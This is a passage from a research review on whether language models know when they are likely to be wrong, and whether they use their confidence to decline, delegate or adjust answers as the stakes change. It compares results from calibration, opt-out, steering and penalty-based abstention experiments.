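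The most extreme ratings came from Gemma 4 31B, answering MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, without written reasoning. It gave a confidence of 100 in 292 of its 296 valid responses but got only 60 percent of those questions right. These ratings had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level. Ratings on a scale of ten labelled levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", had an AUROC of 0.64. The probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, measured on the full set of 500 questions, had an AUROC of 0.80, the highest of any model without written reasoning. The model's computation therefore contained considerable information about its errors, almost none of which appeared in its numerical ratings.

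### Predictions before an attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2026), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task before attempting it. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, leading models predicted their own success better than chance, but their predictions did not improve with familiarity, and reasoning models had no advantage. The survey also covers work by Huff and Ulakçı, who found that GPT models largely failed to predict their own later memory performance. Cash and colleagues found that models had trouble adjusting their confidence based on past results, but did not find this limitation in people.

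The sixth task in Cacioli's battery also had the model make a choice before answering. It could answer directly for full credit if right, take a hint for at most half credit, or decline for a quarter. A model with a better than even chance of being right should therefore answer directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 98.6 percent of items and averaged 0.91 points, well above the half point a hint could earn. Cacioli interprets the high rate of direct answers as monitoring without regulation, but the payoffs suggest that answering directly was usually the better choice.

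MetaMedQA, a medical test by Griot and colleagues, examines whether a model recognises questions it cannot properly answer. Some of its multiple-choice questions are about invented medical concepts, some are malformed, and some have altered answer options. Liu and colleagues list it among the studies that found models lacked awareness of their own limits. A model that always picks the most plausible option could pass an ordinary medical exam and still fail this test. But MetaMedQA mainly tests skills like spotting a drug that does not exist, which is different from doubting a misremembered dose of a real one.

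### Written reasoning and newer models

Liu and colleagues report that Sha and colleagues found long reasoning raised accuracy but made self-assessment worse. Sha's study used only tasks that involve manipulating digits. In Cacioli's battery, the standard version of Qwen 80B scored 29.5 points and the reasoning version scored 1.5.

In a more favourable result, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that prompting open models to work step by step made their stated confidence considerably more informative. Kumaran ran Qwen 3 235B with and without reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.70 with reasoning and 0.65 without, but on a test of short factual questions it was 0.54 with reasoning and 0.56 without. Kumaran did not design these runs as a matched comparison. The evidence so far does not support a general rule, and the effect of reasoning probably depends on the model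 and the task.

More capable models still have this problem. In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), the stated confidence of GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on mathematics had AUROCs of 0.64, 0.58 and 0.69. Calibration also varies widely between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

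*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested more recent models on 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents, asking each question three times. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90. Its confidence averaged 98.5, but only 83 percent of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave more informative ratings. It was right on 95 percent of the answers it rated 90 or above and 65 percent of those it rated in the 80s. The automatic marker rejected some right answers because of their wording, so GPT-5.6-sol was probably less overconfident than these figures suggest, though its ratings still barely varied.

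### What a good rating can conceal

A model can achieve a high AUROC without detecting anything about its individual answers. Suppose a model gets 45 of 50 easy questions right and 15 of 50 hard ones. If it rates all its answers to the easy questions 9 and all its answers to the hard ones 4, its AUROC is 0.81, even though the ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones within either group. The model only needs to have learned which kinds of question tend to be difficult.

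The main results of *Beyond Confidence* pool many different tasks, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that a model's ratings may reflect having learned that similar questions are easy. When they controlled for outside ratings of each task's difficulty, the models' own ratings of effort, ability and understanding kept most of their predictive value. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, as one would expect if the ratings reflected each model's own ability. Both findings are evidence against the idea that the ratings reflect only how easy similar questions are, but larger models might simply have learned to describe tasks as easier. A stricter test would check whether a model's own ratings predict its errors better than another model's ratings do.

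A model that gives informative ratings may still not act sensibly on them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked models to reflect before answering and let them abstain. Gemini 3.0 Flash gave more informative ratings when it considered effort and ability as well as confidence, but its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was still only about 53 percent, compared with 52 percent when it had to answer every question.

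## Experiments that let models decline a question or hand it over

Some researchers test whether models use their confidence by giving them a choice and scoring only that choice. The choice is usually between answering a question and either declining it or handing it to someone else.

### Tests borrowed from animal psychology

Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* that psychologists rely on behavioural tests to study animals because animals can't rate their confidence in words. The best known is the opt-out test, in which the animal can attempt a task or decline it. As Watson (2024) describes in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, the animal gets a fixed reward for declining and a larger one for success. If these rewards are f and R, an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success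 is above f/R. To do well, the animal has to distinguish tasks it is likely to succeed at from those it isn't.

In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys viewed a series of images and then took a test on which of two had appeared first. They declined the harder tests more often, and they were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they could not decline.

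There is reason to distrust what language models write about themselves. Their training text contains a great deal of human introspection, so a model can produce a convincing self-report from memory. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well as they fit the models that wrote them. To test metacognition without relying on self-reports, Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the animal tests into two games whose rules are unlikely to appear in a model's training text.

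### The Delegate Game

In the Delegate Game, a model answers each question itself or passes it to a simulated teammate, aiming to maximize the team's number of right answers. It starts with a record of 50 earlier questions, which shows the teammate's results but not whether the model's own answers were right. Errors carry no penalty, so the model should delegate whenever it is less likely to be right than the teammate. If the teammate gets 40 percent right, for example, the model should delegate any question on which its own chance of being right is below 40 percent.

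Ackerman tested 17 models on four sets of questions. Two were existing tests, GPQA (multiple-choice science problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), and the other two used the same questions with the answer formats swapped. Each model had already answered all the questions in a baseline test, so Ackerman could check whether it later delegated the ones it had got wrong.

A model could do this without any self-knowledge by delegating questions that look hard. To allow for this, Ackerman used partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together once a third has been taken into account. If r(xy) is the ordinary correlation between the choice to answer and baseline correctness, and z is the apparent difficulty of the question, then

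r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

If choice and correctness have a correlation of 0.4, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with apparent difficulty, the partial correlation is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.2, half the original. Ackerman controlled for several surface features at once, including the question's topic, length and share of non-alphabetic characters. For GPQA, Ackerman also controlled for human ratings of difficulty. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman added the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

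After these controls, many models still tended to keep the questions they had got right, but the highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was about 0.3. Correctness is a demanding standard, because a model can use its confidence perfectly and still score poorly if that confidence is a weak guide to its errors. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the baseline answer probabilities:

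H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy of a model's answer probabilities is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when the options are equally likely. The partial correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Entropy could be computed only for multiple-choice questions, and only for models that return token probabilities.

The results varied considerably across question sets. Few models showed the effect on all four, though neither question type nor answer format made a consistent difference. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, gives one reason for the variation. Eight of 11 models were more accurate on the GPQA questions they kept than on the full set, but only two were on SimpleQA, where GPT-4o kept too many questions and Claude 3 Haiku too few. Both errors concern the threshold for keeping a question,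 not how informative the model's confidence is.

Some models were very reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models showed a significant bias towards answering in almost every condition, while Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much. Ackerman suspects that later training gave the models these habits. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than either partner would have alone, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

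Surface features often predicted delegation just as well as correctness or entropy did, and models sometimes used these features badly. Several models were more likely to delegate factual questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Nearly 30 percent of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy.

The effect could also have a mechanical explanation. When a model can write either an answer or the letter for "delegate", a strong candidate answer might be more probable than that letter even if the model never assesses its confidence. Ackerman ran a version in which the model first wrote only its decision and answered later. The effect became smaller but generally remained. Delegation also followed entropy more closely than the models' stated confidence did in most cases, and it depended less on surface features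 than stated confidence did. Both results support the decision to score choices.

### The Second Chance Game

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test again and is told that its earlier answer was wrong, which may or may not be true. It has to give a different answer without seeing the earlier one. A model that could predict its usual answer would avoid giving it.

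Answers also change when only the wording of the prompt changes. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version that told the model its response had been lost and asked it to choose again. The score is

(change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

A model that changed 20 percent of its answers under the neutral prompt and 50 percent in the game would score 0.375. Many recent models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

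A model might also change its answers by guessing, by choosing implausible options or by becoming more erratic. Guessing is unlikely, because nearly all the models did better than chance on the questions they had originally got wrong. To test the other two explanations, Ackerman checked whether models switched to their second choice from the baseline test and whether their answer probabilities became more spread out. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports that when GPT-4o changed an answer, it picked its former second choice 44 percent of the time on GPQA and 73 percent on the factual set, compared with the 33 percent expected from choosing at random among the other three options.

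Models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain at baseline. If they were predicting their answers in order to avoid them, we would expect the opposite, since confident answers should be the easiest to predict. A simpler explanation is that the instruction somewhat lowers the probability of the most likely option, which changes the answer only when another option is almost as likely. The network would still need to represent which option is most likely, but it would not need to simulate its own behaviour.

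### Four phases of answering and abstaining

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues went further by trying to change a model's confidence to see whether its choices changed too. The study has four phases.

In Phase 1, models answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions in a four-option format and could not abstain. The researchers adjusted the option probabilities with a temperature fitted on 1,000 other questions (4.1 for GPT-4o), then took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Because they measured confidence before models could abstain, the choice to abstain could not influence the measurement.

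Phase 2 added a fifth option, abstaining. GPT-4o chose it for 56.6 percent of the questions and got 69.1 percent of the rest right, compared with 63.7 percent when it had to answer every question. The last column below shows an estimate of how accurate each model would have been on the questions it declined, based on subtracting its correct answers in Phase 2 from those in Phase 1. The estimates are rough because they treat two separate runs as one.

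| Model | Accuracy with no option to abstain | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions | Estimated accuracy on declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 59% |

(For Gemma and Qwen, Kumaran and colleagues state accuracies of 60.5 and 73.1 percent on answered questions, but their own counts of right and wrong answers give the lower figures in the table.)

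All four models declined questions they were only somewhat less likely to get right. GPT-4o gave up about 340 right answers to avoid about 230 wrong ones. Under the scoring scheme that subtracts λ points for each error, this raises its score only if λ is above about 1.5.

Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a curve that predicts abstention from confidence c:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁c)))

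The threshold is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, c = −β₀/β₁. The reported threshold is about 77 percent for GPT-4o and 38 percent for Gemma. GPT-4o's figure is uncertain, because the coefficients listed for confidence alone (2.746 and −4.871) imply a threshold of 56 percent. GPT-4o's abstention rate also falls gradually as confidence rises, so the model sometimes answered when its confidence was well below the threshold and sometimes abstained when it was well above.

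The researchers compared confidence with other possible influences on GPT-4o's decisions to abstain: how often the model answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how closely the question matched related Wikipedia text, and the question's general meaning as measured by a separate language model. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these, but it left most of the variation in abstention unexplained (pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 would be perfect prediction).

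### Steering confidence up and down

Phase 3 used steering, which requires access to a model's hidden states, so Kumaran and colleagues ran it on Gemma, an open model. They selected 25 questions on which Gemma's best option was far more probable than abstaining and 25 on which the margin was small. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The difference between the two groups' average hidden states gave a "high confidence" direction. They then added this direction, or its reverse, to the hidden states while Gemma processed 500 new questions.

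Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28 percent of these questions. Its abstention rate rose to 66.5 percent with the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0 percent with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2 percent with the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7 percent with the strongest high-confidence steering.

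This is good evidence that the steered direction affects abstention, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence in an answer. Kumaran and colleagues defined it by the margin between the best answer and abstaining, so it might partly represent a tendency to choose option 5. They took it from Phase 2 because a steering direction should come from the setting where it is used. A direction from Phase 1, which had no fifth option, would have been a cleaner test.

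The same problem affects their analysis of how steering works. They attribute 67 percent of its effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real options and 26 percent to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option 5 was more probable than each of the others. Shifting probability away from option 5 is therefore almost the same as making Gemma abstain less, so it is not surprising that the shift accounts for most of steering's effect.

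### Following an instructed threshold

In Phase 4, the researchers told the model to rate its confidence silently and answer only if that confidence was above a given level, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more as the level rose, and its accuracy on the questions it answered improved by about 1.1 percentage points per step. Its Phase 1 confidence and the instructed level had about equally strong effects on whether it abstained.

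GPT-4o did not follow the rule exactly. On questions where its confidence was 80 percent, it should have answered at any instructed level below 80, but it abstained half the time at a level of 46. It also gave too much weight to differences in its own confidence. One extra point of confidence offset a 1.8-point increase in the instructed level, whereas under the rule it should offset only one point. The corresponding figures were 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma.

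Stated confidence also predicted abstention. In a separate step after Phase 1, Kumaran and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer on a ten-label scale like the one in Kumaran's separate study of stated confidence. These ratings were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the answer probabilities. Yet they improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, in both Phase 2 and Phase 4. The separate study found a similar mismatch. The researchers suggest that the models evaluate the answer a second time, in addition to using the evidence that produced it. If so, that second evaluation affects whether the models abstain but is a poor guide to whether their answers are right.

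### How much the set-up shaped the results

The Phase 2 prompt strongly encouraged models to abstain. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, and the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry." The abstention rates and thresholds therefore don't establish how these models behave without such a warning. The warning matters less for the finding that models abstained more when their confidence was low, since every question came with the same prompt.

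Kumaran and colleagues also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4 percent of the questions despite the warning, leaving little to analyse. The claim that confidence guided abstention in every model therefore applies only to the four models that abstained more often.

Gemma needed a different prompt in Phase 4. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5 percent of the questions until the instructed level reached 80 percent, and the level had no significant effect on its choices. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at the 100 percent level. Choosing a prompt this way favours finding a strong effect of the instructed level, but it doesn't directly favour finding a link between abstention and confidence, so the evidence for that link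 is more secure. Thirteen of the 20 paraphrases produced abstention rates above 80 percent at the top level, so the chosen one was not an outlier. Even so, a model can't be relied on to follow a threshold in use if whether it does so depends on the prompt's wording.

### Self-knowledge or a good sense of difficulty

As with ratings, it is unclear whether models base these choices on information about their own state, such as whether they have recalled a fact, or only on a sense of which questions tend to be hard. The difference matters for a question like the nurse's. A request for a common antibiotic dose looks routine, so the model could detect that it has the rate wrong only from information about its own memory.

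Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own mind that other people lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without observing her own behaviour. Researchers apply this idea when they test whether a model can predict its own errors better than another model can. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which models inferred the temperature setting used to generate their text. A different model given the same text did just as well, so the result need not reflect introspection.

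Much of the information that predicts a model's errors is available outside the model. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) predicted each model's failures from how often five other models failed on the same item, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. A probe of the model's own hidden states reached only 0.58 to 0.72, and asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.72 to 0.84. The comparison somewhat favors the first method, because counting other models' failures requires marked answers, which no model has when it is deciding whether to answer. But it shows that largely the same questions are hard for different models.

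There is also evidence that models have some private information about themselves. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could. It also cites a study of judgments about language in which similarity between models explained most of such an advantage. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. Across all the questions, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage.

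Any two models were both right or both wrong on 75 to 80 percent of the questions, and Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this agreement was hiding a difference between probes of a model's own hidden states and probes of another model's. When they looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own hidden states predicted its success slightly better for factual questions, but not for mathematics. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC when the comparison included a larger outside model. This may be an overestimate, because on these questions anything the other model's hidden states contain about that model's own success points to the wrong answer, which puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. But that disadvantage would not exist unless hidden states contained some information specific to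 each model, so the result still supports a small amount of private information about facts.

The controls in the choice experiments rule out the simplest version of the sceptical view, because length, topic and estimated difficulty for people do not fully account for delegation or abstention. The controls can't rule out subtler cues, such as how familiar a name looks. The measure of meaning that Kumaran and colleagues used as a control captured only 23 percent of the variation in its source data, so it left out much of what a model might detect in a question. Ackerman acknowledges that some surface cues may remain. Researchers who study animals face the same difficulty. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, no existing test fully rules out explanations that don't involve metacognition.

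The steering experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because a network that judged difficulty only from a question's wording would still represent that judgment in its hidden states, and steering the representation would still change how often it abstained. Gemma's hidden states also showed little sign of direct knowledge of correctness. Just before the answer, a probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and the information it picked up beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention.

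The most relevant evidence comes from the models other than GPT-4o, because their difficulty score was GPT-4o's record on the same questions. Adding each model's own confidence to that score raised the pseudo-R² for predicting abstention from 0.026 to 0.084 for Gemma, from 0.011 to 0.088 for Qwen and from 0.017 to 0.139 for DeepSeek. This suggests that their choices depended on something more specific to each model than shared difficulty. But GPT-4o's record was an average over shuffled options, while each model's confidence came from a single presentation of the question. A fairer comparison would test whether GPT-4o's confidence on the same question, with the options in the same order, predicted another model's abstentions as well as that model's own confidence did.

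## Experiments that change the cost of a wrong answer

A model may abstain when it is unsure but not consider how much the answer matters. To test this, researchers keep the questions the same and change the stakes. Some state the stakes in the prompt as points won or lost. Others describe a situation, such as one in which a patient could be harmed, and the model has to judge how serious a mistake would be. The nurse's question about a child's dose is of the second kind because it includes no explicit penalty.

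### Penalties from 0 to 100

In a test called RiskEval, Wang and colleagues gave ten models questions from GPQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts). Each prompt stated the scoring rule but not the threshold that follows from it, λ/(1 + λ), so the models had to work it out. The researchers varied the penalty λ from 0 to 100 and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

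The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be correct. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues measured the loss by dividing the average score by 1 + λ. Abstaining every time scores 0, and getting everything wrong scores close to −1 when the penalty is high. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.537 at penalties of 10 or more. When the researchers replaced its decisions with those the optimal rule would make from its stated confidence, the score rose to −0.087, so the model could have avoided most of its losses by applying that rule to its own confidence ratings.

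But −0.087 is still worse than the score for abstaining every time, and all ten models on this test fell below that score. Their stated confidence was so inflated that they answered too often even when the right rule was applied. Inflated confidence can also make a model look more rational than it is. At high penalties, Qwen3-Next-Thinking's decisions agreed with the rule 49 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for GPT-5-mini, probably because Qwen's average confidence of 94 percent was often high enough to justify answering under the rule.

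The failure to act on confidence is clearer in GPT-5-nano's results on GPQA. Its confidence averaged 68 percent, below the 91 percent needed to justify answering at a penalty of 10, yet at high penalties only 0.5 percent of its decisions agreed with the rule.

GPT-5-mini probably left about a third of the questions unanswered, although Wang and colleagues say that models almost never abstained. It scored −0.537, but its calibration figures suggest that only about 10 percent of its answers were right, which would have put its score near −0.9 if it had answered every question. GPT-5-mini also declined many questions on SimpleQA, so it may tend to abstain regardless of the penalty.

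### A bet that no one should take

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, had found a similar weakness in older models. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered four-option questions from GPQA, a medical licensing exam and a general test covering 57 subjects. The models could refuse any question for 0 points. The researchers used six sets of payoffs, which imply very different thresholds for answering.

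| Points for a right answer | Points for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 89% |
| 1 | −4 | 80% |
| 4 | −1 | 20% |
| 8 | −1 | 11% |
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 0 | −1 | Answering never pays |

A random guess among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so a model should answer every question when the confidence threshold for answering is 20 percent or lower, but the models still refused some. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, they should have refused every question, but on GPQA they refused only 6 to 42 percent.

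Wu and colleagues then removed the questions and offered the same payoffs as a plain gamble on one of four boxes. The models refused the bad bet 93 to 99 percent of the time. They could recognise a bad bet on its own, but mostly failed to when they also had to answer a question.

This suggested splitting the task into three separate prompts. The model first answered the question, then rated its confidence, then chose whether to submit the answer given that confidence and the payoffs. On GPQA with an 8-point penalty, the average score rose from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the three steps in a single prompt barely helped (−3.43). The separate prompts also helped reasoning models, raising DeepSeek-R1's score from −1.41 to −0.23 and o3-mini's from −1.74 to −0.52. All these scores are still below the zero that a model would get by refusing every question.

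With separate prompts, GPT-4o scored −0.05 with the 8-point penalty but −1.12 with the 4-point penalty, although a smaller penalty should make it easier to score well. This is probably because GPT-4o put its confidence in many answers between 80 and 89 percent, which is high enough to answer at the smaller penalty but not at the larger one. It was right on only about half the questions. If that explanation is right, GPT-4o applied the payoffs sensibly, but its confidence was far too high.

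### Repeats on newer models

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering had the higher expected score only when the model's chance of being right was above 70 percent. GPT-5 mini answered 68 percent of the questions. Raising the penalty to 100 points moved that threshold to 99.4 percent, but the model still answered 69 percent of the questions.

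GPT-5 mini responded more to the reward for abstaining. When that reward rose from 0.4 to 40 points, the model still answered about 43 percent of the questions, although abstaining was always better because a correct answer earned only 1 point.

Plain instructions had a large effect on how often models answered. When Zong and colleagues added five general principles to the prompt, such as "Always tell the truth", the share of questions answered fell from 68 to 56 percent. Multiplying the penalty for a wrong answer by 100 had not changed it. With no payoffs in the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97 percent of the questions when asked only for an answer and 29 percent when told to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

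The most detailed replication is Moon (2026), *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, which tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of their training, and then eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The prompt included the threshold, following the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. The models only had to abstain if their chance of being right was below, say, 75 percent.

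At that threshold, the 12 small models abstained on 20 percent of the questions on average. Moon then added a line telling them to reply with only their answer or "I abstain", and abstention rose to 91 percent. With this line, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should make models abstain more.

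The models that received the extra line already declined 93 percent of the questions at the lowest threshold, so they had little room to abstain more. But four of the other models declined between 38 and 66 percent with the same line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

Moon also checked for consistency on individual questions. A model that declines a question when the threshold is 50 percent should not answer it when the threshold is 75 percent. One version of OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, was inconsistent in this way on 40 percent of the questions, although the average across the 12 versions was 13.5 percent.

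### Why some experiments find that stakes matter

These results are largely compatible with the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that confidence predicts abstention. Confidence can determine which questions a model declines even if the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't change how many it declines. This would happen if the model used a fixed confidence threshold.

That doesn't explain everything, because GPT-4o did abstain more when Kumaran and colleagues raised the threshold in its instructions. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues found a similar result with four frontier models, which abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75 and 90 percent, though, all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. The experiments differ in several ways that might explain why their results differ.

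| Experiment | What the prompt stated | Question format | Models | Effect of higher stakes on abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Payoffs | Multiple-choice and open | Ten, mostly small or cheap versions | Almost none |
| *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* | Payoffs | Multiple-choice | Six from 2024 | Too weak |
| Zong and colleagues | Payoffs | Open | GPT-5 mini | None from the penalty, some from the reward for abstaining |
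| Moon | Threshold and payoff for abstaining | Open | Open models, 3 to 32 billion parameters | Slight or in the wrong direction |
| Kalai and colleagues | Threshold and payoff for abstaining | Open | Four frontier models | More abstention |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Threshold | Multiple-choice | GPT-4o and three open models | More abstention |

The question format does not seem to matter much, since both formats appear among the strong results and among the weak ones.

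Stating the threshold may help because the model then doesn't have to calculate it. That calculation is easy to get wrong. For example, the preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for a 75 percent threshold as 2 points, but their formula gives 3. Both experiments that found a clear increase stated the threshold. But Moon also stated it, and the models did not respond to it, so a stated threshold is not enough by itself.

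Moon made the task even easier by giving the models the probability. Moon showed each model its own answer, told it that the answer had, for example, a 70 percent chance of being correct, and asked whether to give that answer when the threshold was 50 or 90 percent. On Moon's measure, a model that follows the rule exactly scores 1 and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 small models averaged 0.04. They did somewhat better (0.18) when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, much as the older models did better with a plain gamble. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 when shown its own answers, but on ordinary questions its abstention rate rose by only 3.4 points between the lowest and highest thresholds.

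The wording of the prompt has the largest measured effect. Moon expressed the 75 percent rule in three other ways and got abstention rates of 10, 24 and 35 percent. When the prompt gave no threshold but permitted the model to say "I don't know", the rate was 55 percent. The prompts in the conflicting experiments also encouraged opposite behavior. Both versions of the RiskEval prompt told the model to "Provide your best answer", which fits poorly with an option to abstain, so the flat abstention rates may partly reflect the model following that instruction. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o declined 47 percent of the questions even with a threshold of only 10 percent, so something other than the threshold was leading it to abstain.

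The choice of models probably matters too. In three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model responded more to a stated probability, and the frontier models responded to the rubric that had no effect on small models. But size can't be the whole explanation, because large DeepSeek models responded in one experiment and not in the other.

On this evidence, differences in wording explain the largest share of the disagreement, while model size and stating the threshold explain less. A firmer conclusion would require testing the same frontier models on the same questions with each of these prompts.

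### When points have consequences

A penalty stated in a prompt has no real consequence for the model. A model that has no reason to adjust its answers for imaginary points might still do so for real ones, and the nearest equivalent of real points for a language model is the reward used in training.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on school mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost points. The model got about 70 percent of its answers right, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 2.34 points. With penalties below that level, the trained model abstained on 1 to 3 percent of new problems. With a penalty four times the break-even level, it abstained on at least 99 percent, including every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before training.

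Real rewards therefore changed the model's behaviour far more than points in a prompt usually do. But the model learned a single policy for all the problems, even though the best response to a high penalty was to keep answering the ones it could reliably solve.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combined the two methods. It put a different threshold in the prompt for each training question and scored the answer by the matching penalty, so the stated points affected the model's reward. After training, the model's refusal rate was still insensitive to the threshold in the prompt. The lack of consequences is therefore not the only reason models ignore stated stakes.

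### Stakes the model has to infer

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* does not establish how models behave when the risk appears only in a description, such as a doctor's notes on a patient.

*Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, used the topic of a question as a stand-in for the stakes. It gave models questions with two answer options, both wrong, and counted how often the models pointed this out or supplied the right answer. They objected about as rarely to medical questions as to simple sums, whereas models that were more careful when more was at stake should have objected more often to the medical questions.

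This result is weak evidence that models ignore stakes. Recognizing that both answers are wrong takes only addition for a sum, but it takes medical knowledge for a question about anaesthesia, and that added difficulty could have hidden any extra care by the models. An exam question about anaesthesia also puts no patient at risk. Finally, the prompt told models to reply only with A or B, and other wordings of that instruction raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 405B objected to the sums from 42.5 to 80 percent.

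In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) recorded the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B for 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes questions. They subtracted the low-stakes average from the high-stakes average to get a "high-stakes" direction. Adding this direction while the model answered a low-stakes question made the reply more hesitant, with words such as "carefully". Subtracting it while the model answered a high-stakes question made the reply more direct.

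The paper gives examples but no rates. When asked whether to go for a walk or do some stretching, the steered model advised the user to think about long-term financial goals before buying a laptop. This reply was cautious but did not address the question, so the direction may represent the usual subjects of serious questions, such as money and careers, as much as their seriousness.

The tone of a reply is also a poor measure of care. If a model misremembers the rate for the child's antibiotic, adding "please consider this carefully" doesn't correct the dose. Asking for missing information is more useful, and Cahyono and Subramanian also measured how often five models did this when given 100 questions about major decisions. DeepSeek-Chat asked six or more questions in 61 percent of its replies and o4-mini in 51 percent, while GPT-4o asked none in 42 percent. The models asked more when the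 right course was less obvious. But all the decisions were serious, so we can't tell from these figures whether higher stakes led to more questions.

### When stakes should make no difference

In *CONTEXTADAPT*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) wrote high-stakes and low-stakes versions of otherwise matched scenarios. The same rule applied in both versions, and the rules covered honesty, confidentiality and autonomy, drawn from professional codes in medicine, law, finance and national security. For example, a doctor should tell a patient about an omission whether its consequences are serious or minor. The researchers asked twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, what they would do or advise, and had a panel of three models judge whether the action followed the rule.

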